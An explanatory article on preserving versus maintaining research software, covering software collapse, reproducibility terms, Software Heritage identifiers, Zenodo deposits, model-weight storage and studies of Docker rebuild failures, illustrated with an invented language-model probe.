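# Archival reproducibility versus ongoing maintenance of research software

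## What is the difference between preserving research software and maintaining it?

Research software is the code that researchers write or adapt to get their results, such as scripts that prepare data, simulations, analysis programs, and the few lines that draw a figure. Almost all of it needs other software to run, including an operating system, a programming language and libraries, which are called its dependencies. Dependencies change from year to year, so code that worked when a paper came out may fail or give different numbers a few years later.

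Preserving research software means keeping a fixed copy of the code, together with what it needs to run as it did at a given date, so that people can check whether it still gives the published result. Maintaining it means continuing to work on it as the models, libraries and hardware around it change, so that people can use the method on current models. The same act can serve one goal and damage the other. For example, a developer who upgrades a library so that a tool runs on a new machine may change the tool's output in the third decimal place, which hardly matters to a new user but matters a good deal to someone checking the paper.

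The Software Sustainability Institute, a British body that supports research software, helped to make a similar distinction. *Software Preservation* (Chue Hong, Crouch and colleagues, 2010) separates "classic" preservation, which aims to keep dormant software intact, from "active or living" preservation, where people still support and use it. The paper adds that software that stays active for longer is easier to preserve afterwards. But it quotes an earlier study's remark that software engineers, who usually retire old versions, are "much less concerned with maintaining reproducibility of past performance".

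### An invented example: a probe from 2023

Suppose that in 2023 a small research group publishes a probe for an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The group, the model and all the figures are invented. "Open" means that anyone can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. As the model processes text, each of its internal layers produces a list of numbers for every word or fragment of a word. These are its activations, and in this model each list has 4,096 entries. The probe is a small classifier that reads the activations at one layer and estimates the probability *p* that the model is giving a false answer because its instructions told it to:

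*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is an equally long list of numbers, *b* is a single number, and σ is a function that maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. The group finds *w* and *b* by training on answers it already knows to be honest or false. The group reports that the probe sorts 91 percent of test answers correctly.

Running the probe again requires the group's scripts, the 4,097 numbers in *w* and *b*, the test questions and the language model's weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It also requires a GPU, a processor that does many multiplications at once, because a model of this size runs very slowly without one. The scripts depend on dozens of libraries to run on the GPU. The group keeps a pinned environment, which is a list of the exact version of every dependency. It also keeps a container image, a stored file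 system with the program and its dependencies ready to run, and the Dockerfile, which contains the instructions it used to build the image.

*ReproBridge* (2026) describes a system for turning a paper's raw code into a reusable package. It counts code, data, saved weights, environment specifications and documentation as the artifacts of a machine-learning study. Even when the code has been released, a newcomer may have to resolve dependency conflicts, guess the intended configuration and work out how raw outputs became the reported score.

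In late 2026, a reviewer and a safety team both want to use the probe. The reviewer doubts the 91 percent and wants to check that the old scripts produce it on the old model. The safety team wants to monitor a new model for the same behaviour and does not need the old one. If the new model's activations have 8,192 entries, the formula cannot be computed with the old *w*. Even if the lengths match, the entries stand for different things. The team needs a port, which is a version of the tool adapted to a new model, library or machine. For a probe, that means collecting fresh activations and training again.

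### Why unchanged code stops working

Konrad Hinsen, a researcher at the French research agency CNRS, coined the term software collapse for unchanged software that stops working because something beneath it changed. Hinsen (2017), in *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, describes the software of computational science as a stack of four layers. From the bottom up, with the probe fitted in:

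1. Operating systems, compilers and other infrastructure that scientists share with everybody else. For the probe this is Linux and the driver that gives programs access to the GPU.
2. Scientific libraries that many disciplines use, such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers in the Python language. The probe also needs a general library for neural networks.
3. A discipline's own tools. Here, a library that loads open language models and exposes their activations.
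4. Project scripts: the code that collects the activations, trains the probe and computes the 91 percent.

Software in each layer depends on all the layers below it, so a change in any of them can break it. The project scripts are the most vulnerable, because hardly anyone maintains them after the project ends.

Software that stops working because its dependencies changed is commonly said to "rot". Hinsen prefers "collapse", because the files stay the same while the layers beneath them change, like the ground under a house in an earthquake. "Rot" suggests that the author neglected the software, while "collapse" directs attention to whoever changed the lower layers. In a Boing Boing forum thread, *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*, a developer who looks after a 15-year-old telemetry product objected that nobody has to adopt a new version of Python, and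 that when you move your software to a new platform "it's you that's shifting". Hinsen replied that scientists work differently. They share source code, list a dependency with no version or with something like "2.3 or higher", and update everything at once, some weekly and some whenever they get a new laptop. Hinsen granted that the argument doesn't apply in the same way to packaged programs, whose developers control the dependencies when they compile.

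The developer's advice amounts to keeping a snapshot, which is good advice for the code behind a single paper but does not always suffice. *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues, 2023) describes analyses of public data from the CMS particle physics experiment that ran on a frozen old version of Linux. They stopped working when the data servers began to require stronger encryption than that system could provide, even though nobody had changed the analyses. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an attempt to rebuild 18,904 old packages of Android apps. Missing dependencies caused 76 percent of the failures, while 94 percent of the packages that did build were still bit-for-bit identical. "Collapse" describes both cases better, though many people now use the two words interchangeably.

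Hinsen lists four ways a developer can deal with changes in the software their code depends on. Katz (2017), in *Is software reproducibility possible and practical?*, gave them short names: teardown (accept that the code will be short-lived and start again when it collapses), repair (fix the code as it breaks), flexible (write code that keeps working when its dependencies change) and bedrock (build only on software that stays stable). Hinsen knows of no proven technique for writing flexible software. Bedrock exists, and banks have kept COBOL programs running for decades, but Katz thinks it limits innovation too much for research. That leaves repair for the tools in layer 3, which have communities to support them, and teardown for most of layer 4.

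These choices interfere with each other. When the maintainers of the model-loading library update it to suit new models, they may rename a function that the 2023 scripts call, which breaks the probe. Hinsen thinks that more testing and more concern for stability in layers 2 and 3 would prevent much of this damage. A snapshot avoids the problem for one project by keeping all its software layers at one date. If other groups take up the probe, somebody may also build it into a layer-3 tool, where it has a chance of being maintained.

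### Re-running, reproducing, reusing and replicating

*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2018) distinguishes five meanings of "it works", using a tiny Python program that takes ten random steps left or right.

A program is re-runnable if people can execute it again, which requires a description of an environment in which it runs. The first version of the random walk is not re-runnable in this sense because it uses commands that exist only in Python 2. A program is repeatable if successive runs give the same output. For a random walk, that means fixing the seed, the number that sets the starting state of the random-number generator. A program is reproducible if another researcher can get the published result from the original code and inputs. It is reusable if others can easily run, understand and modify it. Work is replicable if the article describes the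 method well enough for somebody to write new code and get the same results.

Repeatable code can still fail to be reproducible without producing an error message. In Benureau and Rougier's random-walk example, with the seed fixed at 1, the walk ends at −2 under Python 2.7 to 3.2 and at 0 under Python 3.3 to 3.6, because the behaviour of the random-number module changed between those versions. Both results are valid random walks. Benureau and Rougier conclude that authors should record the exact version they used, which is more useful to a later reader than a statement that the program works with "Python 3.x and above".

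They also point out that whether code can be re-run depends on its surroundings, and that re-running it gets harder with age. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) examined 39 machine-learning repositories frozen at particular versions. At first, 13 could be evaluated, and limited restoration work brought the total to 24. Making a stored snapshot run again is called revival. The paper cautions that a failure today does not prove that the code failed when it was published.

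The reviewer who wants to get 91 percent from the probe's old scripts needs them to be re-runnable, repeatable and reproducible, and a snapshot is the way to achieve all three. The safety team wants to reuse the code with its new model, and reuse over several years takes maintenance. Replication tests the finding and does not need the old code to run. A third group could read the paper, write its own probe and see whether it catches false answers. Benureau and Rougier have in mind new code written from the same description, but for a claim about language models, replication can also use new data and new models.

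Benureau and Rougier argue that the snapshot is still necessary even with replication, and they give a convincing example. Someone who rewrites the random walk with NumPy's generator, which uses the same algorithm as Python's own, and gives it the same seed gets a different walk, because the two libraries process the seed differently. The original code is needed to explain the discrepancy, since the written description does not mention this difference. Similarly, if the third group's probe reached only 74 percent, the old scripts could show whether the finding is fragile or the group had read the activations one layer too high. But if the 2023 scripts contain a bug, re-running them will reproduce both the bug and the 91 percent. Benureau and Rougier treat reproducible code as the minimum scientific standard and reusable code as a "stretch goal".

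Researchers do not use "reproducibility" and "replicability" consistently. According to *Replicability or reproducibility?*, Claerbout, the pioneer of the subject, used "reproduction" for running the same software on the same inputs and "replication" for writing new code, and many later authors switched the two. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) at one point recommended the switched usage. Its current definitions, as given in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), switch the words back, so that reproducibility means a different team using the same set-up and replicability means a different team using a different set-up. Katz uses the reverse of these definitions and invites readers who disagree to swap the words as they read.

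### Seven things to do with ageing software

Chue Hong and colleagues list seven options for aging software and match them to purposes such as legal compliance and reuse. Their descriptions also show which of the two questions each option can answer.

| Option | What the owners do | Question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical preservation | Keep the original hardware and software going in the same state | Does it still give the published result? |
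| Emulation | Run the unchanged software on a program that mimics the old machine | Does it still give the published result? |
| Hibernation | Store the software with the knowledge needed to bring it back | Does it still give the published result? (after a revival) |
| Migration | Adapt the code to new platforms and keep its functions the same | Can I use it today? |
| Cultivation | Open up development so that outsiders share the work | Can I use it today? |
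| Deprecation | Retire the software formally, with no preparation for a return | Neither |
| Procrastination | Nothing | Neither |

The first three rows differ from the next two in how exact the behaviour has to be. Technical preservation is the only option for which Chue Hong and colleagues say without qualification that the software will perform exactly as the original did. An emulator should do so too but may have quirks, and migration guarantees little beyond the major functions. Matthews, Shaon and colleagues, whose earlier work on software preservation fed into the framework, use the term "adequacy" for a standard under which whoever rebuilds the software tests it against properties specified in advance. The probe's developers would have to specify whether 90.8 percent is close enough to count as reproducing a result of 91 percent.

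The probe's container image is one of the options that leave the software unchanged, although it neither preserves a machine nor emulates one. Katz relays the researcher C. Titus Brown's complaint that containers are black boxes, good for exact repetition but poorly suited to being taken apart and built on. This is a serious problem for the safety team but a minor one for the reviewer.

Technical preservation is easy at first and gets harder. The UK Data Archive, which curates social-science data, had scripts that ran only with version 13 of the statistics package SPSS. The scripts had taken about a person-year of specialist work, so the archive kept machines running that version. When this became too burdensome, the staff wrote a conversion tool that handles versions 6 to 18 and will itself need upgrades.

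Hettrick, in *Approaches to software sustainability*, describes hibernation as a process with a beginning and an end, whereas keeping software in working order takes continuous investment. The probe's developers could spend a fortnight in 2023 writing documentation, saving test data and depositing everything in an archive, and then stop. Porting the probe to the best model of 2024 would keep it current for about a year. Chue Hong and colleagues note, however, that a careless hibernation may go unnoticed until it is too late to correct. Hibernated software may also need more work later. *Recommendations for Best Practices for Data Preservation and Open Science in HEP* (2025) cites CERNLIB, an old program library from the physics laboratory CERN, as a case where the loss of a key component can force a laboratory to adapt preserved software or maintain the component itself.

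Particle physicists have faced the choice between freezing and porting for longer than most. H1 and ZEUS, two experiments at the HERA collider in Hamburg, took data until 2007. ZEUS encapsulated its software, sealing it in an environment where it could keep running, while H1 combined encapsulation with migration to newer systems. Frozen software runs into security requirements, as the CMS analyses did. Porting is limited by a shortage of people, since somebody has to confirm that the ported software still behaves properly, and the physicists who could do so drift away once an experiment is over. Basaglia and colleagues describe both systems as functional and count 62 publications from the two experiments after 2012, so the record does not show which approach is better.

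A project can also do both, and a good snapshot makes a later port easier. Roberto Di Cosmo, who directs the source-code archive Software Heritage, recommends having an AI model translate ten-year-old code from an obsolete language into a modern one, a job he thinks people dislike and do badly (Software Heritage, *Software rot*, 2025). Somebody must then check that the new version does what the old one did. The simplest way is to run both on the same inputs, which requires an old version that still runs.

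## What must be saved for a snapshot to run again, and where can it be kept?

The reviewer who wants to run the 2023 probe again needs much more than its scripts. *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (Alliez, Di Cosmo et al., 2019) argues that reproducibility requires researchers to identify both a program and its whole environment precisely, and to keep all of it openly available. For the probe, this means eight parts. One archive rarely suits them all because they differ so much in size. The scripts might fill a few hundred kilobytes, while the language model takes up 14 gigabytes.

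### The parts of the probe's snapshot

| Part | What it is for the probe | What the reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Scripts that collect activations, train the probe and score it | The exact procedure; only the paper's description remains |
| Dependencies | The pinned environment, a list of library versions | Any record of which versions gave 91 percent |
| Container image | The same libraries, installed and ready to run | A working environment; the reviewer must rebuild it from the list |
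| Weights | The 4,097 numbers in *w* and *b*, and the language model itself | Without *w* and *b*, the trained probe; without the model, any way to produce activations |
| Data | Questions, answers and the labels "honest" or "false" | Anything to score the probe on |
| Random seeds | Numbers that set how the scripts shuffle and split the answers | The same division into training and test answers |
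| Hardware notes | Type of GPU, driver version, precision of the arithmetic | An explanation for small numerical differences |
| Reference outputs | The value of *p* for every test answer | A way to tell a harmless difference from a serious one |

The group should keep both the pinned environment and the container image, even though they overlap. The image saves the reviewer from finding and installing dozens of old packages. The pinned environment is a short text list that somebody can read and edit if the image no longer starts. Keeping both does not guarantee that either will still work after several years.

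A missing seed does the most damage when it also determines which answers are used for testing. Suppose the group has 10,000 labelled answers, and its script picks 2,000 at random for testing and trains the probe on the rest. A reviewer without the seed who draws a new 2,000 will include, on average, 1,600 that the saved probe was trained on, and the score will probably be too high. Saving a list of the test answers is safer than saving only the seed, because the same seed can produce different numbers under another version of Python, as happened with Benureau and Rougier's random walk.

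Notes on the hardware should be kept with the snapshot because two types of GPU may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding in the last digits. The notes should include the GPU driver, which is part of the host machine and isn't saved in a container image.

Reference outputs are easy to forget because the paper already gives the result. But if the reviewer gets 90.8 percent instead of 91 (1,816 correct answers out of 2,000 instead of 1,820), four borderline answers may have flipped because of rounding. Or the probe may now get 54 answers wrong that it used to get right, and 50 right that it used to get wrong, which would point to a real fault. The reviewer can tell which happened by checking the old value of *p* for every answer.

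The group could also save the activations for the test answers. If the probe reads one list of 4,096 numbers per answer, at two bytes each, the 2,000 lists take up about 16 megabytes. With these and the saved *w* and *b*, anyone can recompute the 91 percent on a laptop, with no GPU and no language model, even if the model's weights disappear. The activations cannot replace the weights, though, because recomputing the result does not show that they came from the model in question.

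### Software Heritage keeps the source code

Software Heritage is a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016 to collect all publicly available source code and its development history. Its crawlers regularly visit code-hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab, and package collections such as PyPI, which supplies most Python libraries. Software Heritage doesn't filter what it collects, arguing that nobody can know in advance which code will matter. It gives the example of PHP, which Rasmus Lerdorf released in 1995, long before it became one of the most popular tools for building websites.

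The probe's scripts may therefore already be in the archive if the group published them on GitHub. If the crawler has missed the latest version, anyone can use a service called Save Code Now to request a visit, which usually finishes within minutes. The archived copy remains even if the group later deletes its own.

Many projects contain identical files, such as the text of a common licence or a copied library. To avoid storing duplicates, Software Heritage calculates a hash for each file, a short string that a fixed procedure derives from the file's bytes. In practice, different files have different hashes, so when a crawler brings in a file whose hash is already in the archive, Software Heritage does not need to store it again.

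The archive then uses hashes to connect the files. The record for a directory lists the name and hash of everything in it. The record for a revision, which is one saved state of the project, contains the hash of the top directory and the hashes of the revisions just before it. A release, such as version 1.0, points to a revision. The top-level record, which Software Heritage calls a "snapshot", lists all the project's branches and releases as the crawler found them on a given day. This snapshot covers only source code and may lack most of what a program needs to run.

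Each hash in this structure, called a Merkle graph, depends on the hashes below it, so a change to one file changes every hash above it. If the probe's developers correct one script out of 40, the archive adds the new script, new records for the directories that contain it and a new revision, which shares the other 39 files with the old one. But the archive has to follow all these links to put a project back together. Software Heritage asks people to download code from its original site while that site still exists, and warns that exporting the full history of a huge project can take days.

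Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025* (2026) counts more than 27 billion unique files from 421 million projects in its archive, up from nearly 18 billion files from 282 million projects in January 2024. The files take up about 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. Other institutions host complete copies, and the report lists one in Bologna and one that opened in Greece in September 2025. The archive can grow this large because source code is small. The whole collection takes up about as much space as 14,000 language models with 70 billion parameters each.

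Software Heritage concentrates on source code, because people can read it, and does not actively collect executable programs, so it is not a place to keep the probe's container image. It may well have the source code of the libraries inside the image, since it archives PyPI, but somebody would have to reassemble them into a working environment.

Small files are an exception, because Software Heritage keeps any binary files in a project's repository, the folder whose history the developers record. The probe's 4,097 numbers take about 16 kilobytes at four bytes each, so the group can store them next to the scripts and the archive will take both. Save Code Now does not preserve information outside the repository, so if the only explanation of how to choose the layer is in a discussion on the project's GitHub page, the group should copy it into a text file among the scripts.

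### Computing a SWHID from a six-byte file

Every object in the archive has a SWHID, an identifier that anyone can calculate from the object itself. *Core identifiers*, part of the public SWHID specification, gives the procedure. For files, it is the same as in Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code. A worked example in *Secrets Revealed*, a guide to Git from Stanford University, therefore applies to both. It uses a file containing the word "sweet" and a line break.

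1. Count the bytes. Five letters and a line break make 6.
2. Write a header that consists of the word "blob", a space, the number 6 and a byte with the value zero.
3. Put the contents of the file after the header and apply SHA-1, a standard hash function. The result is `aa823728ea7d592acc69b36875a482cdf3fd5c8d`.
4. Add the prefix `swh:1:cnt:`, in which 1 is the version of the scheme and "cnt" stands for content.

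The full identifier is `swh:1:cnt:aa823728ea7d592acc69b36875a482cdf3fd5c8d`. The name of the file plays no part in it, and nor does the date.

File names are stored in the directory's record. If a directory contains only a file named "rose", its record consists of the code 100644 for an ordinary file, a space, the name, a zero byte and the file's 20-byte hash, for a total of 32 bytes. With the header "tree", a space, 32 and another zero byte in front, the record's SHA-1 hash is `05b217bb859794d08bb9e4f7f04cbda4b207fbe9`, and the prefix becomes `swh:1:dir:`. Renaming the file would change the directory's hash but not the file's.

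Even a tiny edit produces an unrelated hash. In an example from the Git manual, a file containing "version 1" has a hash that begins 83baae61, and after the text is changed to "version 2", the hash begins 1f7a7a47. A reviewer can take a copy of the probe's scripts from any source, calculate the directory's SWHID and compare it with the one in the paper. If the two match, the reviewer has the right scripts.

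Software Heritage recommends that authors cite the directory, because its hash depends only on the files, their names and a few simple permissions. The hash of a revision also depends on the developer's name, the time and the earlier history, so the same scripts in a new repository would have a different revision hash.

This check detects accidental changes very well but is weaker against a determined forger. In 2017, researchers at CWI in Amsterdam and at Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The danger to an ordinary research project is slight, because a forger would have to prepare both versions in advance.

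In April 2025 the SWHID became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670. The "H" originally stood for "Heritage" and now stands for "Hash", a change Di Cosmo had proposed because the identifiers work without the archive and for more than source code. The probe's developers can therefore calculate a SWHID for the container image or the 14 gigabytes of weights, even though Software Heritage will store neither.

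### Zenodo takes the other parts

Zenodo is a general research archive that CERN and OpenAIRE, a European open-science project, launched in 2013. It accepts files in any format, so a container image, model weights and a spreadsheet of reference outputs can all go in one record. Once the depositor has described the files and published the record, Zenodo registers a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals give to articles.

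Zenodo gives a first deposit two DOIs, one for that specific version and one for all versions together, according to its support page *What is DOI versioning?* If the group publishes version 1.0 of the probe and later 1.1, it will have three DOIs. A paper that reports the 91 percent should cite the DOI for version 1.0, because the general one also covers later versions, which may give a different score.

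Developers who use GitHub can automate the deposit by giving Zenodo access to their account and switching on the repository they want to preserve. According to a short guide for researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2025), GitHub then packs the code for each release into a single file and notifies Zenodo, which creates a record, stores the file and registers the DOI. This works only for releases made after the developers connect the two services, and it covers only what GitHub packs, which for the probe is just the scripts. The probe's developers could easily believe that they had archived everything, but they need to upload the container image and the language model's weights themselves.

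Zenodo promises to store deposits for as long as CERN exists, which is a stronger promise than most research groups could make. CERN was founded in 1954 and, according to Zenodo's *Infrastructure* page, has an experimental programme that will run for at least another 20 years. Zenodo keeps two replicas of each file on separate disk servers and makes a daily backup about 3.5 kilometres away. It also stores two checksums per file, which are hashes used to detect changes to the contents. The storage system uses one of them to find and repair damage on a disk. These measures protect the stored files but don't test whether a container image still starts.

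Safe storage does not guarantee quick access. In *Zenodo performance*, Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge (2026) reported in September that the site had become slow and that uploads and downloads sometimes failed. They attributed this partly to automated traffic, including traffic from AI systems, and wrote that adding infrastructure was no longer enough. A reviewer can wait a day for a file, but a nightly automated test that downloads 14 gigabytes from Zenodo would be poorly designed.

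A Zenodo record can hold up to 100 files and 50 gigabytes by default, according to the help page *Manage files*. If the probe's container image takes 10 gigabytes, it fits in one record with the 14 gigabytes of weights and leaves plenty of room for the data. A test set with one text file per answer would far exceed the 100-file limit, so the group would have to pack those files into a single archive first.

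### DOIs and SWHIDs

Since 2024 researchers have been able to get both kinds of identifier from one deposit. Software Heritage (2024) announced that it would automatically archive code from Zenodo and compute a SWHID for it. According to Zenodo's help page *Archive software*, this applies only to software records with a single compressed file. If the group puts its scripts, container image and weights into one record as separate files, Zenodo will probably not pass the scripts on. Two records that refer to each other would avoid this, one with the compressed scripts and one with everything else.

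Di Cosmo (2023), in *SWHID specification kickoff meeting*, compares a SWHID to the chemical formula NaCl, which anyone who knows the notation can connect to table salt. A DOI is more like a passport number, which only a register connects to its holder. A DOI therefore works only as long as somebody maintains the register and updates the address when a file moves.

Alliez and colleagues object to the common advice to make software citable by depositing a copy in an archive such as Zenodo and attaching a DOI. They accept that a DOI is good enough for crediting authors, but for reproducibility they want an identifier that does not rely on a lookup service, because people can abuse such services. The publisher Wiley, for example, used fake DOIs to trap web crawlers and caught researchers as well.

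A Zenodo DOI may not always lead to the same files, because depositors can add, remove or change them for a month after publication. Two reviewers who follow the same DOI three weeks apart could therefore download different scripts. They could not detect the difference from the DOI alone, but the two sets would have different SWHIDs. Depositors can also delete a whole record during the first 30 days, or later with the support team's approval. OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) explains that Zenodo replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" page, so the DOI still works but the files are no longer available there.

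These are reasons to add a SWHID, but the DOI is still useful. Like a DOI, a SWHID cannot bring back a lost file. The abstract of the standard, ISO/IEC (2025), explicitly excludes how to obtain a copy of the object that a SWHID identifies. Someone with only the 40 characters and no archive to search cannot reconstruct the scripts. A paper on the probe should print the DOI so that readers can find the record, and the SWHID so that they can check what they have downloaded.

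### Where to keep the weights

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, ten times as much as the probe's model and far above Zenodo's standard limit of 50 gigabytes per record. Zenodo's help page *Manage storage quota* describes an extra 150 gigabytes per user, which depositors can divide among their records as they like. A depositor who uses all of it on one record can store 200 gigabytes there.

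| Parameters | Size at 2 bytes each | Room in one Zenodo record |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | Fits in the standard 50 GB |
| 25 billion | 50 GB | Just fills the standard 50 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | Fits with 90 GB of the extra allowance |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | Fits with the whole allowance |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | Far too large |

OpenAIRE's *Zenodo* still mentions a one-time quota of 100 gigabytes, which Zenodo grants case by case and which would be too small for the model with 70 billion parameters. Zenodo's own page is the better guide, and *Latest platform improvements and updates* (Guglielmetto-Chaleard, 2026) adds that depositors can now request more space while they prepare a record. But one model of this size leaves only 60 gigabytes of the allowance, which is too little for a second. The group could split the second model across three records of less than 50 gigabytes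 each, since Zenodo does not limit the number of such records, but the reviewer would then have to reassemble it.

Researchers who study open models rarely upload the weights themselves. They usually rely on a model hub, a website for downloading models, of which Hugging Face is the best known. Such a hub records the history of each model's files, much as Git does for code, and gives every revision an identifier. The probe's scripts should use that identifier to load a fixed revision. Otherwise they will load the latest one, in which the model's developers may have changed the file that controls how the model splits text into words and fragments. That would change the activations even if the weights stayed the same.

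A fixed revision determines which files the scripts request, but doesn't guarantee that those files stay online. A model's owner can delete it from the hub, and the company that runs the hub could change its terms or close it. Zenodo's promise to keep files depends on CERN's survival, which makes it better suited to a snapshot that has to last for decades. Saving a second copy of the probe's 14-gigabyte model on Zenodo takes the group little effort. The group must first check that the model's licence allows it to redistribute the weights, because Zenodo holds depositors responsible for that. Groups that study a commercial model through a company's service have no weights to save, and lose the model when the company withdraws it.

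When a model is too large to copy, the group can at least calculate a SWHID for each weights file and store the list with the scripts. If the model later disappears from the hub but another laboratory still has a copy, the reviewer can use the list to check whether that copy matches the model the group used in 2023.

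## Do containers and pinned environments keep old code running?

A container image stored in 2023 contains the same files in 2026, but rebuilding it from its Dockerfile in 2026 may produce different files or fail. People use "Docker" for both, so a paper that offers "a Docker environment" may provide either the image or the Dockerfile.

### Which lines of a Dockerfile change their meaning

Suppose the probe's Dockerfile has six lines, and that `requirements.txt` is the group's pinned environment:

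```
FROM python:3.10-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
COPY . /app
CMD ["python", "/app/score_probe.py"]
```

| Line | What it does in 2023 | What it does a year later |
|---|---|---|
| `FROM` | Starts from a ready-made image with a small Linux system and Python 3.10 | May start from a newer image with the same name, with other system libraries and a later bug-fix release of Python |
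| `RUN apt-get` | Installs Git from the servers of Debian, a version of Linux | Installs whichever version the servers now offer |
| `COPY requirements.txt` | Copies the list of library versions | The same |
| `RUN pip` | Downloads the listed libraries from PyPI | Downloads the same versions, if PyPI still has them, and perhaps newer versions of anything the list leaves out |
| `COPY .` | Copies the scripts | The same |
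| `CMD` | Sets the command that starts the scoring | The same |

Three of the six lines fetch something from the internet, and the pinned environment controls only one of them. The group can fix the first line by adding the base image's hash after its name, so that Docker uses only that image. For the fourth line, the list has to include both the libraries that the probe's scripts use directly and the libraries that those need. The second line is harder to fix because Debian's ordinary servers drop many old versions when new ones replace them, so a Dockerfile that specifies an old version of Git may fail. Debian has a separate archive of old packages that goes back to 2005, but the group would have to configure the Dockerfile to use it.

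None of this affects a reviewer who has the image. Docker built it in 2023 as a stack of layers, each holding the files that one instruction added or changed, and running the image does not repeat those instructions. But images are large, usually work on only one type of processor, and are hard to inspect or alter. A reviewer who wants to change one library and check whether the result is still 91 percent needs a Dockerfile that still builds.

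Pinned versions also get no security updates. The reviewer wants the 2023 libraries, including their bugs, but the safety team wants the patched versions.

### What happened to 5,298 Docker builds

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reviewed 56 publications that give advice about Docker and found that they contradict each other. For example, Peikert and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sharing either an image or a Dockerfile guarantees a replicable environment, but Nüst and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a Dockerfile was very unlikely to recreate an image precisely. Few of the publications supported their claims with measurements.

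The three researchers then ran their own test using the logs of automated builds on GitHub. They selected 5,298 builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023, excluding any with steps outside Docker that they could not repeat. Less than two years later, they ran each build again in a fresh virtual machine with the original code and settings. Of these builds, 3,836 (72 percent) still produced an image.

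The logs also showed where 3,620 of the original images had been uploaded. The researchers could download only 1,541 of them; the other 2,079 (57 percent) were no longer accessible. The images therefore disappeared more often than the Dockerfiles failed. Many were probably routine builds that nobody meant to keep, so the figure is weak evidence of how long images last in a proper archive. But it does suggest that the registry a developer happens to use is a poor place to keep the only copy of an image.

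For 1,096 images, the researchers could list the packages in both the original and the rebuilt version. They compared version numbers such as 2.1.3 at several levels of strictness:

| What the original and the rebuilt image had in common | Images | Share of 1,096 |
|---|---|---|
| All packages, in exactly the same versions | 70 | 6% |
| All packages, with the first two parts of the version number the same | 271 | 25% |
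| All packages, with the first part the same | 406 | 37% |
| All packages, in any version | 573 | 52% |

Nearly half of the rebuilt images had gained or lost at least one package. A change in the second part of a version number can alter results. Benureau and Rougier's random walk, for example, ended in a different place after Python went from 3.2 to 3.3. Only images in the first two rows are safe from such a change. If the 1,096 images are typical, fewer than one in 20 builds can still produce an image with exactly the same package versions as the original.

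No rebuilt image had the same hash as its original. This is a weak test, since an image's hash depends on timestamps as well as contents, and none of the projects had used the setting that fixes timestamps. Even when the researchers compared just the file contents, only four images matched completely. In half of the images, more than 34 percent of the files differed.

The sample came from GitHub projects in general, so the rates for research code may differ. Malka and colleagues also expect fewer of the same builds to work if they are tested again later. They did not run the programs inside the images, so a rebuilt image could still fail when used.

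### Good practice explains little of the difference

Malka and colleagues checked each Dockerfile against 22 commonly recommended rules, such as pinning versions, cleaning up temporary files and starting from official images. They did this mostly with hadolint, a program that checks for common faults. The rules accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in whether an image could be rebuilt, 12 percent for exact package versions and 27 percent for the contents of files. Some pinning rules seemed to make the results slightly worse, which the researchers suspect was due to factors they did not measure. Debian packages that are no longer available may be one of them.

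Docker's official images, whose Dockerfiles many people consider a model of expert work, did better. Of 121 official Dockerfiles from October 2023, 106 (88 percent) still built, 16 percentage points above the rest. The difference probably reflects some skill, though these images may also be simpler than a typical project's. Even so, 15 failed in under two years. The probe's developers should pin what they can, but they shouldn't treat a tidy Dockerfile as a substitute for a stored image.

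### Two builds minutes apart can differ

Two images can differ for reasons other than time. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile changed in 2024 and found a Dockerfile that would build in 1,123 of them. The other 877 include repositories that had disappeared and Dockerfiles that may never have worked, so the 56 percent success rate is not comparable with the 72 percent above.

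Solarin built each of the 1,123 images twice with the same tools on the same kind of machine. Only 30 pairs (2.7 percent) were bitwise identical. Fixing the recorded times made another 209 pairs identical, but 884 (79 percent) still differed. Common reasons were installation logs, leftover caches and compiled files. In a separate test of the official image for the Go programming language, the local copy matched the published one in three of five layers. One of the other two differed in size by nine bytes out of about 291,000.

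Most such differences would not change the probe's score, since a date in an installation log, for example, doesn't affect the arithmetic. But they make it harder to check whether a downloaded image came from the published Dockerfile. If untampered builds always matched, anyone could detect tampering by rebuilding the image and comparing hashes. When they rarely match, users have to trust whoever made the image or search through the differences.

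Solarin also shows how to change a small Dockerfile so that two builds produce the same hash. The corrected version adds the base image's hash, a fixed time and an exact version of Flask, a Python library for websites. It also drops the second library that the first version installed, so the comparison slightly favors it. It doesn't pin the libraries that Flask needs, so two builds on the same afternoon can match and a third build a year later can still differ.

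### How Nix and Guix describe an environment

Nix and Guix are package managers, programs that install other software. They are called functional because they treat each package as the result of a function whose inputs are its source code, dependencies and build instructions, so the same inputs should always give the same package.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024), in *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, explain the procedure with nano, a small text editor:

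1. A volunteer writes a definition of nano 7.2. It gives the address of the source code, the hash that the download must have, the build options and the dependencies, here a library called ncurses.
2. Nix turns this into a derivation, an exact build recipe. The derivation refers to the recipe for each dependency, which refers to further recipes, and so on down to the compiler.
3. Nix builds nano in a sandbox, a closed-off area where the build can use only the inputs in the recipe.
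4. It stores the result in a directory whose name contains a hash of all those inputs.

If somebody changes the version of ncurses, the hash changes and nano goes into a new directory, so old and new versions can exist on one machine without interfering. The probe's pinned environment records much less. It lists Python libraries but not the C compiler or system libraries they depend on.

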